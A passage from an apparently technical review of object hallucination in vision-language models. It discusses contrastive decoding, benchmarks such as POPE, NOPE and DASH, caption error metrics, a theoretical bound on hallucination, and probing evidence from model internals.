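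$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{image}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{noisy}}$$

The reasoning is that a model without clear visual input will rely on its language prior, so subtracting the second set should cancel the prior and leave the visual evidence.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examines how VCD affects LLaVA-1.5's answers. The table shows the paper's figures for accuracy and the share of "Yes" answers, along with the rates calculated from them. GQA is another collection of photographs.

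| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" share | Recall | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76% | 2% | 2.7 | +0.7 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85% | 8% | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 85% | 23% | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91% | 35% | 1.7 | −0.5 |

On COCO, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy but nearly quadrupled how often it answered "Yes" for absent objects, the error VCD is supposed to prevent. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering "Yes" too rarely, and VCD made it do so more often. On the GQA questions, where the model already leaned slightly toward "Yes", the same shift lowered accuracy. Sensitivity did not improve in either case.

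This happens because noise does not make the model invent objects, contrary to what the method's designers expected. With noisy COCO images, the model answered "Yes" to only 28% of the questions. Subtracting these scores, which favour "No", pushes the final answer toward "Yes".

Yin and colleagues then built two crude substitutes that would not be expected to cure hallucination. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. On the random COCO questions, this raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD. The second changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, a point above VCD.

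Bendre and colleagues found the same thing by measuring how far VCD moved each answer. It pushed 96.5% of the 257 false "Yes" answers further toward "Yes", by about as much as it pushed the correct ones. They also added a single constant to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores for every question, regardless of the image. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than VCD or either of two related methods did. Signal detection theory predicts a similar figure, since a model with a $d'$ of 2.3 should get about 87.6% right at a neutral criterion.

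Some published gains also come from the choice of baseline. A model can write its most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about an absent cell phone and gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding would always answer "No" here, but sampling would answer "Yes" about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards tokens far less probable than the most probable one, which would usually remove "Yes" in this case. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, this rule alone produced nearly all of VCD's gain over sampling on the popular and adversarial GQA questions, and a little over half on the random ones.

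The gains mostly disappear in captions, which have no "Yes" to favour. In Bendre and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I was 17.3% with sampling, 17.4% with VCD and 13.9% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also did best for two models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL (7.3%, against 8.9% with VCD) and InternVL3 (8.1%, against 9.5%).

### Why naming an object may invite a "Yes"

People mostly ask about things that are in a picture, and the data that models learn from reflects this. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found that in existing datasets of questions about images, only 0.4% of the answers were words such as "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". A model trained on such questions loses almost nothing by assuming that whatever a question names is there. (The 0.4% does not include a plain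 "No", so yes/no questions may teach a different lesson.)

The NOPE benchmark focuses on the missing cases. ChatGPT received a photograph's caption and object labels, listed related objects that they didn't mention, and rewrote template questions about those objects. A typical question is "Where is the spoon in the picture?", and the right answer is "Nowhere". Human reviewers judged about 92% of the questions valid.

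All ten models scored below 10% on questions of this kind, which included some from older datasets. Counting any negative word as correct raised the best result to only 18%. InstructBLIP also scored about 18% by this looser standard, but it correctly denied 84% of absent objects on POPE's random questions. The studies may have used different versions of InstructBLIP, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the form of the question matters a great deal. A model can simply answer no to "Is there a spoon?", whereas to answer "Where is the spoon?" correctly it has to reject the assumption that there is one.

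The scores are probably too harsh, however. A model that replied "There is no spoon in the picture" would get no credit under any of Lovenia and colleagues' measures, because they count only set answers or matching words. A newer benchmark, *PVFH-Bench* (2026), avoids this by using a language model to grade replies. When a question is, for example, whether an absent object is to the left or right of a real one, the grader accepts any reply that rejects the premise.

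NOPE's results also show that a bias towards answering "Yes" can't be the whole explanation, because none of its questions call for that answer. The models did better on questions about people and numbers than on questions about colours, objects and places. Lovenia and colleagues attribute this to training data in which questions about people and numbers have fewer possible answers. Models fine-tuned for question answering did worse when the absent object suited the scene, which matches the pattern in POPE's adversarial version.

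A model also cannot simply learn to answer "No" whenever a question mentions something absent from the image. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) gives the example of an empty hanger and the question "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" The right answer is "Yes", even though the picture shows no clothes.

### Images that reliably produce a false "Yes"

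POPE's questions cover 80 kinds of object in a few hundred photographs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, instead searched billions of web images for ones that make a particular model see a particular object. Their procedure for one object, say a leopard, goes roughly like this:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a VLM report a leopard without showing one.
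2. In one variant, these descriptions serve as search queries. In the other, an image generator starts from them and adjusts its pictures until the VLM says "Yes" and a separate object detector finds no leopard.
3. A search retrieves 20 real images for each query. The procedure keeps those for which the VLM says "Yes" and the detector finds nothing.
4. For each of these, a second search retrieves 50 similar images, to see whether the error recurs.
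5. The images that fool the model again are grouped into clusters.

For 380 objects and three models (PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT), this produced more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. Some clusters have an obvious explanation. For example, PaliGemma reported ptarmigans in pictures of bare mountainsides, where ptarmigans live, and cellos in pictures of sheet music. Others have no obvious explanation. PaliGemma reported leopards in photographs of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist, although the beads pictured were of another kind. One version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves and bare feet.

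Because the detector can miss objects, Augustin and colleagues checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's images by eye. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were unclear. They also checked the images for PaliGemma's 137 "Yes" answers that were scored as false on POPE. The object was visible in 25.5% of those images and another 22.6% were unclear, so up to about half of these answers may have been correct.

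Errors this regular suggest misperception, or at least a wrong association between a kind of image and a word, more than a low threshold for answering yes. Differences between models partly support this. On images that fooled other models, Qwen2-VL-7B said "Yes" 19% of the time and the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT 56%, yet the two recognised real objects about equally often (85% and 87%), so greater caution can't explain the gap. In another pair that differed only in the vision encoder, the model that wrongly said "Yes" less often (43% against 60%) also recognised fewer real objects (77% against 83%), so caution may account for some of that difference.

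The wording of the question had little effect on the LLaVA-NeXT models, which gave a false "Yes" about 80% of the time on average over 11 wordings. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but only 31% with "Is … in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. Training on a question whose answer is sometimes "No" seems to help, but the benefit doesn't carry over fully to other wordings.

From images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, Augustin and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, and tried it on models that had played no part in choosing them:

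| Model | False-alarm rate, POPE | False-alarm rate, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 2.7% | 59.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% | 23.3% |

(GPT-4o-mini's POPE figure excludes the 22.5% of images for which it gave no valid reply.) These images are deliberately hard, so the right-hand column doesn't predict errors on ordinary photographs, but it shows that a low rate on POPE doesn't guarantee a low rate on other images. Augustin and colleagues tested only answers on these images, not captions, so it is unclear whether a model that says there is a leopard among the beads would also mention one in a caption.

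Training can reduce these errors without merely making a model answer "No" more often. After Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on DASH images and on pictures that do contain the objects, its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. The model correctly answered "No" for more absent objects and "Yes" for more present ones. Its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and its average score on two standard captioning tests also fell slightly.

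### Leanings in newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 rarely answer "Yes" to everything, but strong leanings toward one answer persist. In *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "Yes" on NaturalBench, a set of paired questions and images designed to be difficult. After training on preferences between better and worse answers, the models tended to favour "No". *VaPR* attributes this change to better perception and reasoning. A stricter criterion for answering "Yes" would also move models from favouring "Yes" to favouring "No", and the share of "Yes" answers alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

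In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from a familiar object and asked ten models about the missing part. The models tended to report it as present, in some cases even when an external tool had indicated that it was absent. The test set is small, and Guo and colleagues do not claim to have measured how common the error is.

The clearest measurements of response bias in leading commercial models come from a different task, judging whether a portrait is a photograph or AI-generated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time, a criterion of −1.10, while Llama 4 Maverick favored "photograph", with a criterion of +1.45. People from their twenties to their sixties had criteria close to zero, but the best models still had higher sensitivity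 than young adults. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis of 2026 models for questions about whether an object is present.

The closest parallel to the traffic light case in current models is in *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026). Wu and Latecki asked eight models, including Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, whether two objects in a photograph had the same colour or material, and also asked about each object separately. For one image, all eight models described a frisbee as white and a dress as red, but seven got the comparison between them wrong. Overall, the separate descriptions implied the right answer for 66% of the comparison questions the models got wrong.

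The models differed in their bias toward answering "same" or "different". Qwen3.5 correctly judged 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched, compared with 51.8% and 76.2% for InternVL3.5. With "same" as the signal, Qwen3.5 had higher sensitivity (1.2 against 0.8) and a far more extreme criterion. It was still the most accurate of the eight models because three-quarters of the pairs differed. When Wu and Latecki replaced "same" with "different" in the question, the models gave contradictory answers on 31% of pairs.

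Showing the models enlarged crops of the two objects raised accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.3%. Giving them their own descriptions helped more. On questions for which the models had described both objects, accuracy was 73% when they answered directly, 80% when they were given the descriptions and the image, and 88% when they were given the descriptions alone. Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias enters when a model decides on an answer with the image present.

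Their method would not transfer easily to absent objects, though. "What is the color of the frisbee?" is a neutral request for a description only if the image contains a frisbee. Asking about the colour of an absent traffic light would be the kind of question that nearly every model failed on NOPE.

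## Why object errors accumulate while a caption is written

A presence question calls for one decision about one object. In a 90-word caption, the model chooses about a hundred tokens or more, and many of those choices could bring in an object that is not in the image. With *v* for the image, *q* for the prompt and *y* for the caption, the probability of the whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

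$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model cannot go back and delete a word. Once it has written "clock", that word is part of the text it uses to predict every later token.

### Language prior and image evidence

Like Sun and colleagues, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, compare each token's probability in a finished reply with and without the image. They subtract the logarithms of the two probabilities:

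$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Rearranging this splits a word's score into two parts. The log-probability without the image is the language prior, and $\Delta_t$ is the image evidence. In this invented example, a model has described a living room and has just written "On the wall there is a":

| Next word | Without the image | With the image | Image evidence $\Delta_t$ |
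|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |
| painting | 20% | 18% | −0.11 |
| mirror | 5% | 10% | +0.69 |

The image has halved the probability of "clock", but "clock" is still the most probable word, so a model using greedy decoding writes it. Suppose someone asks the same model whether there is a clock. Without the image, it gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability. The image again halves the odds of a clock, so "Yes" falls to one in three and the model answers "No". The evidence against the clock is equally strong in both cases, so the contradiction comes entirely from the prior. This is one way the preceding text can move the threshold in the two-threshold reading.

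A question about whether an object is present has its own prior, which in the original LLaVA favoured "Yes" so strongly that the image hardly mattered. But that prior doesn't build up over several sentences about a living room, because the model has written nothing yet when it answers.

The split has limits. Models get little training in writing captions without an image, so their probabilities without one may not be a good measure of their general tendency to predict particular words. Image evidence also includes cues from the rest of the scene. If the text has not yet mentioned a kitchen, a photograph of one can make "fridge" more probable even if it shows no fridge and nothing that looks like one.

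### The chance of at least one error

Suppose every object a caption mentions has the same probability *h* of being absent, and the errors are independent. The chance that a caption with *n* mentions contains at least one error is then

$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

In Chen and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5, 14.3% of the objects mentioned in captions were not in the image (the CHAIR-I score). If each mention carried that risk independently, a caption with three mentions would have a 37% chance of at least one error, and a caption with six would have a 60% chance.

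To check the formula against real captions, we need the number of mentions. Li and colleagues give totals for two models' captions, presumably the short ones for POPE's 500 images. For LLaVA-1.5, we can make a rough estimate from the *CLOSE* paper, where CHAIR marked 431 objects in the model's captions as absent. If there were 500 captions, as there were for Qwen3-VL, each contained on average about 0.86 absent objects and six mentions.

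| Captions | CHAIR-I | Mentions per caption | CHAIR-S if independent | CHAIR-S measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, short | 2.6% | 1.3 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| MiniGPT-4, short | 6.7% | 2.1 | 13% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, detailed | 14.3% | about 6 | about 60% | 49.0% |

InstructBLIP's captions contain too few errors to conclude much from. In the other two rows, the errors fall in fewer captions than independent errors would. LLaVA-1.5 makes about 1.8 errors per faulty caption, compared with an expected 1.4.

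Errors would cluster like this if one led to another, but also if some photographs were harder than others. Suppose half the photographs produced no errors and the other half had an error in 28.6% of mentions. The average error rate would still be 14.3%, but only 43% of captions would contain an error, fewer than the measured 49%. Differences between photographs could therefore explain all of the clustering.

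If errors only accumulated, longer captions would have a higher CHAIR-S but the same CHAIR-I. In Li and colleagues' tests, both usually rose when the prompt asked for a brief description instead of a short caption:

| Model | Average words | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 |
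| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 |

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the rise in CHAIR-S comes from additional mentions. LLaVA's scores correspond to 3.6 independent mentions per caption with the first prompt and 4.7 with the second. If its error rate per mention had stayed at 10.5%, the additional mentions would have raised CHAIR-S from 32.7% to only about 41%. The remaining 22 points come from a higher error rate per mention. For MiniGPT-4, by contrast, about two-thirds of the rise comes from additional mentions.

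Length is also a poor guide when comparing models. MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions of the five and had the second-lowest CHAIR-I.

Li and colleagues tried two more prompts on LLaVA. CHAIR-I was 11.6% when they asked for a "short textual summary" and 14.6% when they asked for a "concise description". Both prompts that asked for a description produced more errors than those that asked for a caption or a summary, perhaps because LLaVA associates the word "description" with the long descriptions in its training data.

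CLIP's encoding is the same for all four prompts, but the additional errors may still come from perception rather than the language prior. A longer description includes small objects in the background, which the model may have misperceived from the start.

### Objects the model picks and objects a tester picks

CHAIR-I is calculated from the objects a model mentions, whereas POPE's false-alarm rate is calculated from absent objects that a tester selects. If LLaVA-1.5 mentions an average of 0.86 absent objects per caption, and a typical photograph lacks 76 of COCO's categories, the average absent category has about a 1% chance of being mentioned. When asked about every category, the same model gives a false "Yes" about 3% to 5% of the time. On average, then, an absent object is less likely to appear in a caption than to receive a false "Yes".

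Captions often contain errors because many objects are absent from each image, and the model could wrongly mention any of them. If 76 objects were absent and each had an independent 1% chance of being mentioned, 53% of captions would contain at least one error. If a tester asked about only three absent objects per image, the same 1% false-alarm rate would produce an error in about 3% of images.

The absent objects that get into a caption are the ones with the highest scores, either because the prior is strong or because the image evidence is mistakenly high. Li and colleagues found that, across four models, 42% to 55% of the invented objects were among COCO's ten most frequent categories, although those ten are only an eighth of the list. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables.

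POPE's adversarial questions target similar objects, but these are chosen using counts from the whole dataset, whereas a caption reflects which objects a given model assigns high probability in one photograph.

These frequencies are only correlational evidence, and they fit two explanations. A language prior would favour common objects and those that usually accompany a dining table. But the models also learned from COCO photographs to connect images with words, so they may be more likely to misread an unclear shape as a chair than as something rare.

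### A theorem about generating and judging

Writing a correct caption seems harder than judging whether an object is present. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for language models in general.

They divide all plausible responses into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. The judging test consists half of valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half of errors, drawn at random with equal probability. The model counts as judging a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges, and err is the probability that it generates an error, then

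$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term *δ* measures calibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates responses above the cut-off and how often such responses occur in the training data.

The bound follows in three steps:

1. If the model judges an error valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. It therefore generates such errors at least as often as a random draw from *E* would pick them.
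2. If the model judges some valid responses to be errors, they lie below the cut-off, and together they have some probability *m* in the training data. A calibrated model must also give about *m* to responses below the cut-off. The valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, so the rest goes to errors.
3. Adding the two amounts gives the bound. The factor of two appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the judging test.

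A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |*V*|/|*E*|, is about half a percent. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 20% of the test items must give a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

A second version of the theorem allows for prompts, which could include an image. Kalai and colleagues mention multimodal inputs, and they count an open-ended response as an error if it contains even one falsehood. By that definition, a caption with an invented clock would be an error.

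However, LLaVA-1.5 does not fit the theorem's assumptions well. The theorem requires training data without errors, but GPT-4 wrote LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions without seeing the images. Kalai and colleagues expect flawed data to increase errors, so this mismatch probably doesn't exempt the model from the predicted errors. They also expect good calibration only in models that have just been pretrained, and LLaVA-1.5 has had further training. The theorem also concerns responses drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, while most caption studies use greedy decoding.

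The bound may also be too weak to matter for captions. If a caption could mention any combination of COCO's 80 categories, a randomly chosen wrong caption would list about 40 of them. Any model would assign such a caption a low probability, so it would rarely misclassify the errors in the test. The theorem avoids this problem because it is limited to plausible responses, but it is hard to define which captions are plausible.

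In the theorem, "judging" a response means comparing the model's probability for the whole response with a cut-off. Answering "Is there a clock in the image?" is a different task, with a different prompt and different probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model's captions contain more errors than its answers to presence questions.

Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for questions with *C* options, one of them correct. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest misjudgment rate that any model of the same family could achieve. This factor is 1 with two options and approaches 2 as the number of options grows. The result is consistent with the idea that a task is harder when there are more ways to be wrong, but it only gives minimum error rates, and actual error rates need not rise with the number of options.

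### Errors become more common later in the caption

Sun and colleagues found that inaccurate text was more common in the later parts of captions in M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 captions by InstructBLIP. People had labelled the text as accurate, inaccurate, unsure or "analysis", meaning interpretation that goes beyond what is visible. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern in LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs, with very few invented objects near the beginning of the captions.

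Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, measured how well the position of an object word, divided by the length of the caption, predicts whether the object is invented. For LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL, a randomly chosen invented object came later than a randomly chosen real one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Position is still a poor detector, because a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the real objects flags only 4.3% of LLaVA-1.5's invented ones. Invented objects evidently don't concentrate at the very end of a caption, perhaps because LLaVA-1.5 often finishes with a general remark that mentions the main subject again.

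Sun and colleagues suggest two possible causes of this pattern. Early errors may lead to later ones, or the model may be following a template. LLaVA-1.5 tends to begin with "This image features" and continue with "In addition to", which requires the caption to name another object whether or not there is one. A simpler possibility is that captions start with the largest and clearest objects, and the model misperceives small objects more often. Errors would then increase towards the end even if the model relied on the image just as much throughout.

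*Qwen Look Again* (2025) presents a proof that attention to the image declines as the reply gets longer. The number of visual tokens is fixed, so their share of all tokens shrinks with every new word. But the proof assumes that the image's influence is proportional to this share. The share also falls only modestly in LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 visual tokens. With 50 tokens of other text before the reply, it falls from 92% to 76% over a 130-token caption. Zheng and colleagues measured how much of LLaVA-1.5's attention went to the image as it named each object, and this measure barely distinguished invented objects from real ones.

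### Removing the image

A more direct way to test whether the image loses influence is to remove it and see how much the next-token probabilities change. Favero and colleagues measure the change with the Hellinger distance. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token *i* with and without the image, it is

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs, the distance fell on average as the caption grew, while the number of invented objects rose. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, also found a steep fall. Sun and colleagues' comparison for a single image is consistent with these findings.

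Favero and colleagues conclude that hallucination stems from "an excessive reliance on the language prior". Their measurements don't establish this, because two quantities that both change with position will be correlated whatever the cause. The distance can also be small because a word is predictable, which they call "contextual pressure", or because the caption already contains what the image showed. Anand and colleagues designed their method around the visual information that the text already carries.

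The average also may not show how the image's influence is distributed. Zhang, Li and colleagues calculated $\Delta_t$ for every token in the replies of LLaVA-1.5 and the 2025 model Qwen2.5-VL. Most values were close to zero, and a small share of the tokens accounted for much of the image's total effect. The large values were spread throughout the replies. If the models had simply used the image less and less, these values should have appeared only near the beginning. So part of the fall in the average may come from an increase in predictable words.

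A sharper test would compare $\Delta_t$ for invented and real objects. A negative value for an invented object would mean that the image made the word less likely, which would suggest that the word came from the prior. A positive value would mean that something in the image made the word more likely, perhaps an object that the model misperceived or merely the type of scene.

Favero and colleagues went beyond correlation by strengthening the image evidence and observing what happened to the captions. Their decoding method, M3ID, changes each token's score to

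$$\log p(y_t \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,\Delta_t, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *λ* sets how quickly the correction grows. The image evidence counts for little more than usual at the start and for much more later on. The method makes no correction when the model is already confident about the next token, so as not to disturb words like "of". In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, M3ID reduced the share of invented objects by 25%. This is better evidence that the prior contributes to caption errors, but about three-quarters of the inventions remained.

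Anand and colleagues found M3ID less effective than two other methods against invented objects that often accompany dining tables, even though M3ID subtracts the language prior, which should favour exactly these objects. They argue that the caption has usually established the scene by the time the model mentions such an object, so the probabilities with and without the image are too similar for subtraction to help. Their own method also contrasts the model with a version that lacks both the image and the most important words of the preceding text.

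### Length, or nothing left to describe

Zheng and colleagues asked whether length itself causes the later errors. They used LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL on 500 COCO photographs and made two changes:

- They cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area, and updated the annotations to match.
- They added two sentences describing the image to the prompt, then asked the model to describe other details.

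Cropping the image or adding sentences to the prompt made invented objects appear earlier in the reply, and adding more sentences moved them earlier still. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a pressure to be complete. A model that has described every object it can recognise, but has not reached what seems like a natural end, adds plausible ones. Cropping leaves fewer objects to describe, and the added sentences already describe some of them.

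Each change leaves a different explanation open. The added sentences cannot alter what LLaVA-1.5 computes at the visual tokens, so worse perception at that stage does not explain the earlier errors. But they put more text between the image and the reply, as a longer reply would. Cropping keeps the prompt and, in LLaVA-1.5, the number of visual tokens the same, so distance from the image cannot explain its effect. But it changes what the encoder receives and cuts some objects off at the edge, which could make them harder to recognise.

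The results also show where inventions occur, not how many there are. A reply that follows two sentences of description starts roughly where an ordinary caption would be after two sentences, so its inventions would come earlier in the reply even if the model wrote exactly what it would have written anyway. The cropping experiment is therefore the more convincing of the two.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave the models five different prompts for each image. On average, only about 30% of the invented objects appeared in just one of the five replies. Inventions should have varied more between replies if they were accidents that became more likely with every word. Something about each image, perhaps again a misperceived shape or the type of scene, seems to lead the models to invent particular objects.

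One test by Zheng and colleagues gives some support to the scene as a cause of invented objects. They asked models to list what was in an image, then imagine what might lie outside the frame. Objects that the models imagined but did not list as visible tended to be the ones they invented in captions. A score based on this ranked a random invented object above a random real one 77.5% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 81.3% in Qwen-VL, but only 60.5% in MiniGPT-4, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to follow instructions. For the first two models at least, many invented objects are ones the model would also predict just out of view. The test doesn't completely separate this effect from misperception, because a model might still put a poorly perceived object in the wrong group.

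Their last experiment shows that a model can make fewer errors without writing shorter captions. They used this test and another based on attention to find objects that a model was likely to invent, then lowered the probability of those words while it wrote. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I fell from 14.6% to 11.9%, and its CHAIR-S from 52.2% to 41.6%. The captions stayed at about 100 words and mentioned almost the same share of the real objects (80.1%, compared with 80.3%). The method also lowered the score of Janus Pro, a 2025 model, on AMBER's version of CHAIR from 6.3% to 5.4%.

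### Defending an early mistake

The best support for Sun and colleagues' suggestion that early errors lead to later ones comes from research on text-only models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes/no question, 500 of each: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions are hard to answer without intermediate steps, but the models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

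After giving a wrong answer, the models produced false justifications for it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing. They argue that the false claims resulted from the models keeping their text consistent with the first word of the answer, not from a lack of knowledge.

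As in Chen and colleagues' same-object test, the researchers checked only false claims, so the recognition rates don't show how often the models would reject true claims.

Telling the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers, eliminating them on the senator questions and bringing them down to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved snowballing.

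The closest parallel in a VLM may be an answer rather than a caption. LLaVA-1.5's statement that the man was standing near the absent traffic light looks like an elaboration of its false "Yes". A caption doesn't have to begin with a yes or no, and its first sentences are usually its most accurate, so there are fewer early mistakes for later sentences to elaborate on. Zhang, Press and colleagues hypothesize that snowballing also occurs in open-ended text.

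Snowballing could explain why errors cluster and why they appear late in a caption, but so could harder photographs and a shortage of real objects. To isolate snowballing, researchers could begin a caption with a sentence that mentions a dining table that isn't in the image, let the model continue, and count the absent chairs and plates it adds. They could then compare that count with the count from a caption of the same image that begins with a true sentence. Zheng and colleagues came close to this test by adding sentences, but those sentences described objects that were in the picture.

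## Evidence from inside the model

If LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors indicate that there is no clock even while the model writes "clock" in a caption, its later "No" matches that information more closely than the caption does. Researchers have looked for such information in several ways, but they rarely track the same object through both the captioning prompt and the yes-or-no question.

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Every token, visual or textual, has a vector called a hidden state, which each layer adds to. Information moves between tokens only through the attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The network predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the last layer. Any information from the image that affects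 a caption or an answer must therefore come from the visual tokens through attention heads.

### Information that is present but unused

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a cut-off. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as images with and without clocks, then test the probe on new images. Each of LLaVA-1.5's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so a probe can find patterns that mean nothing. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore advises comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) makes a related check by retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to see how well it does by chance. The paper also warns that a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing. Its probes read an average over the whole image, which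 could obscure a small clock.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what can be read directly from a vision encoder with what a VLM built on that encoder answers. One of their VLMs closely resembles LLaVA-1.5, with CLIP as the encoder, Vicuna as the language model and the same training data. They chose tasks that depend on looking rather than on background knowledge. For most tasks, they could read the encoder's answer without training a probe. For example, to match a point in one photograph to one of four points in another, they picked the point whose CLIP vector was most similar to the first point's. As a control, they asked the VLM the same questions with a blank image.

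| Task | Read-out from CLIP | VLM's answer | VLM's answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Finding the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The VLM did about as well or better without the image, except on art style. Similar read-outs still worked on the visual tokens in most layers of the language model, so the information was still there. Adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt barely helped. Fine-tuning the language model usually helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector.

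The comparison somewhat favours the read-outs, since they receive the exact positions of the points, while the VLM must find labelled dots in the picture. The tasks also don't test whether an object is present. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs do much better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both. Clocks and traffic lights have names, so a VLM may use more of what its encoder captures about them.

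Fu and colleagues' results show that a probe can find information a model doesn't use in its answer. Their VLM contained the information about which object was closer, but answered as if it had no image. An intervention is a better test of what a model uses, because it changes the information and checks whether the reply changes too.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used masking to highlight the parts of an image that a model's deeper layers had identified as evidence. This made models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families more accurate without any training. So models can fail to use good evidence when they answer questions, as they can when they write captions.

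### Reading objects from the visual tokens

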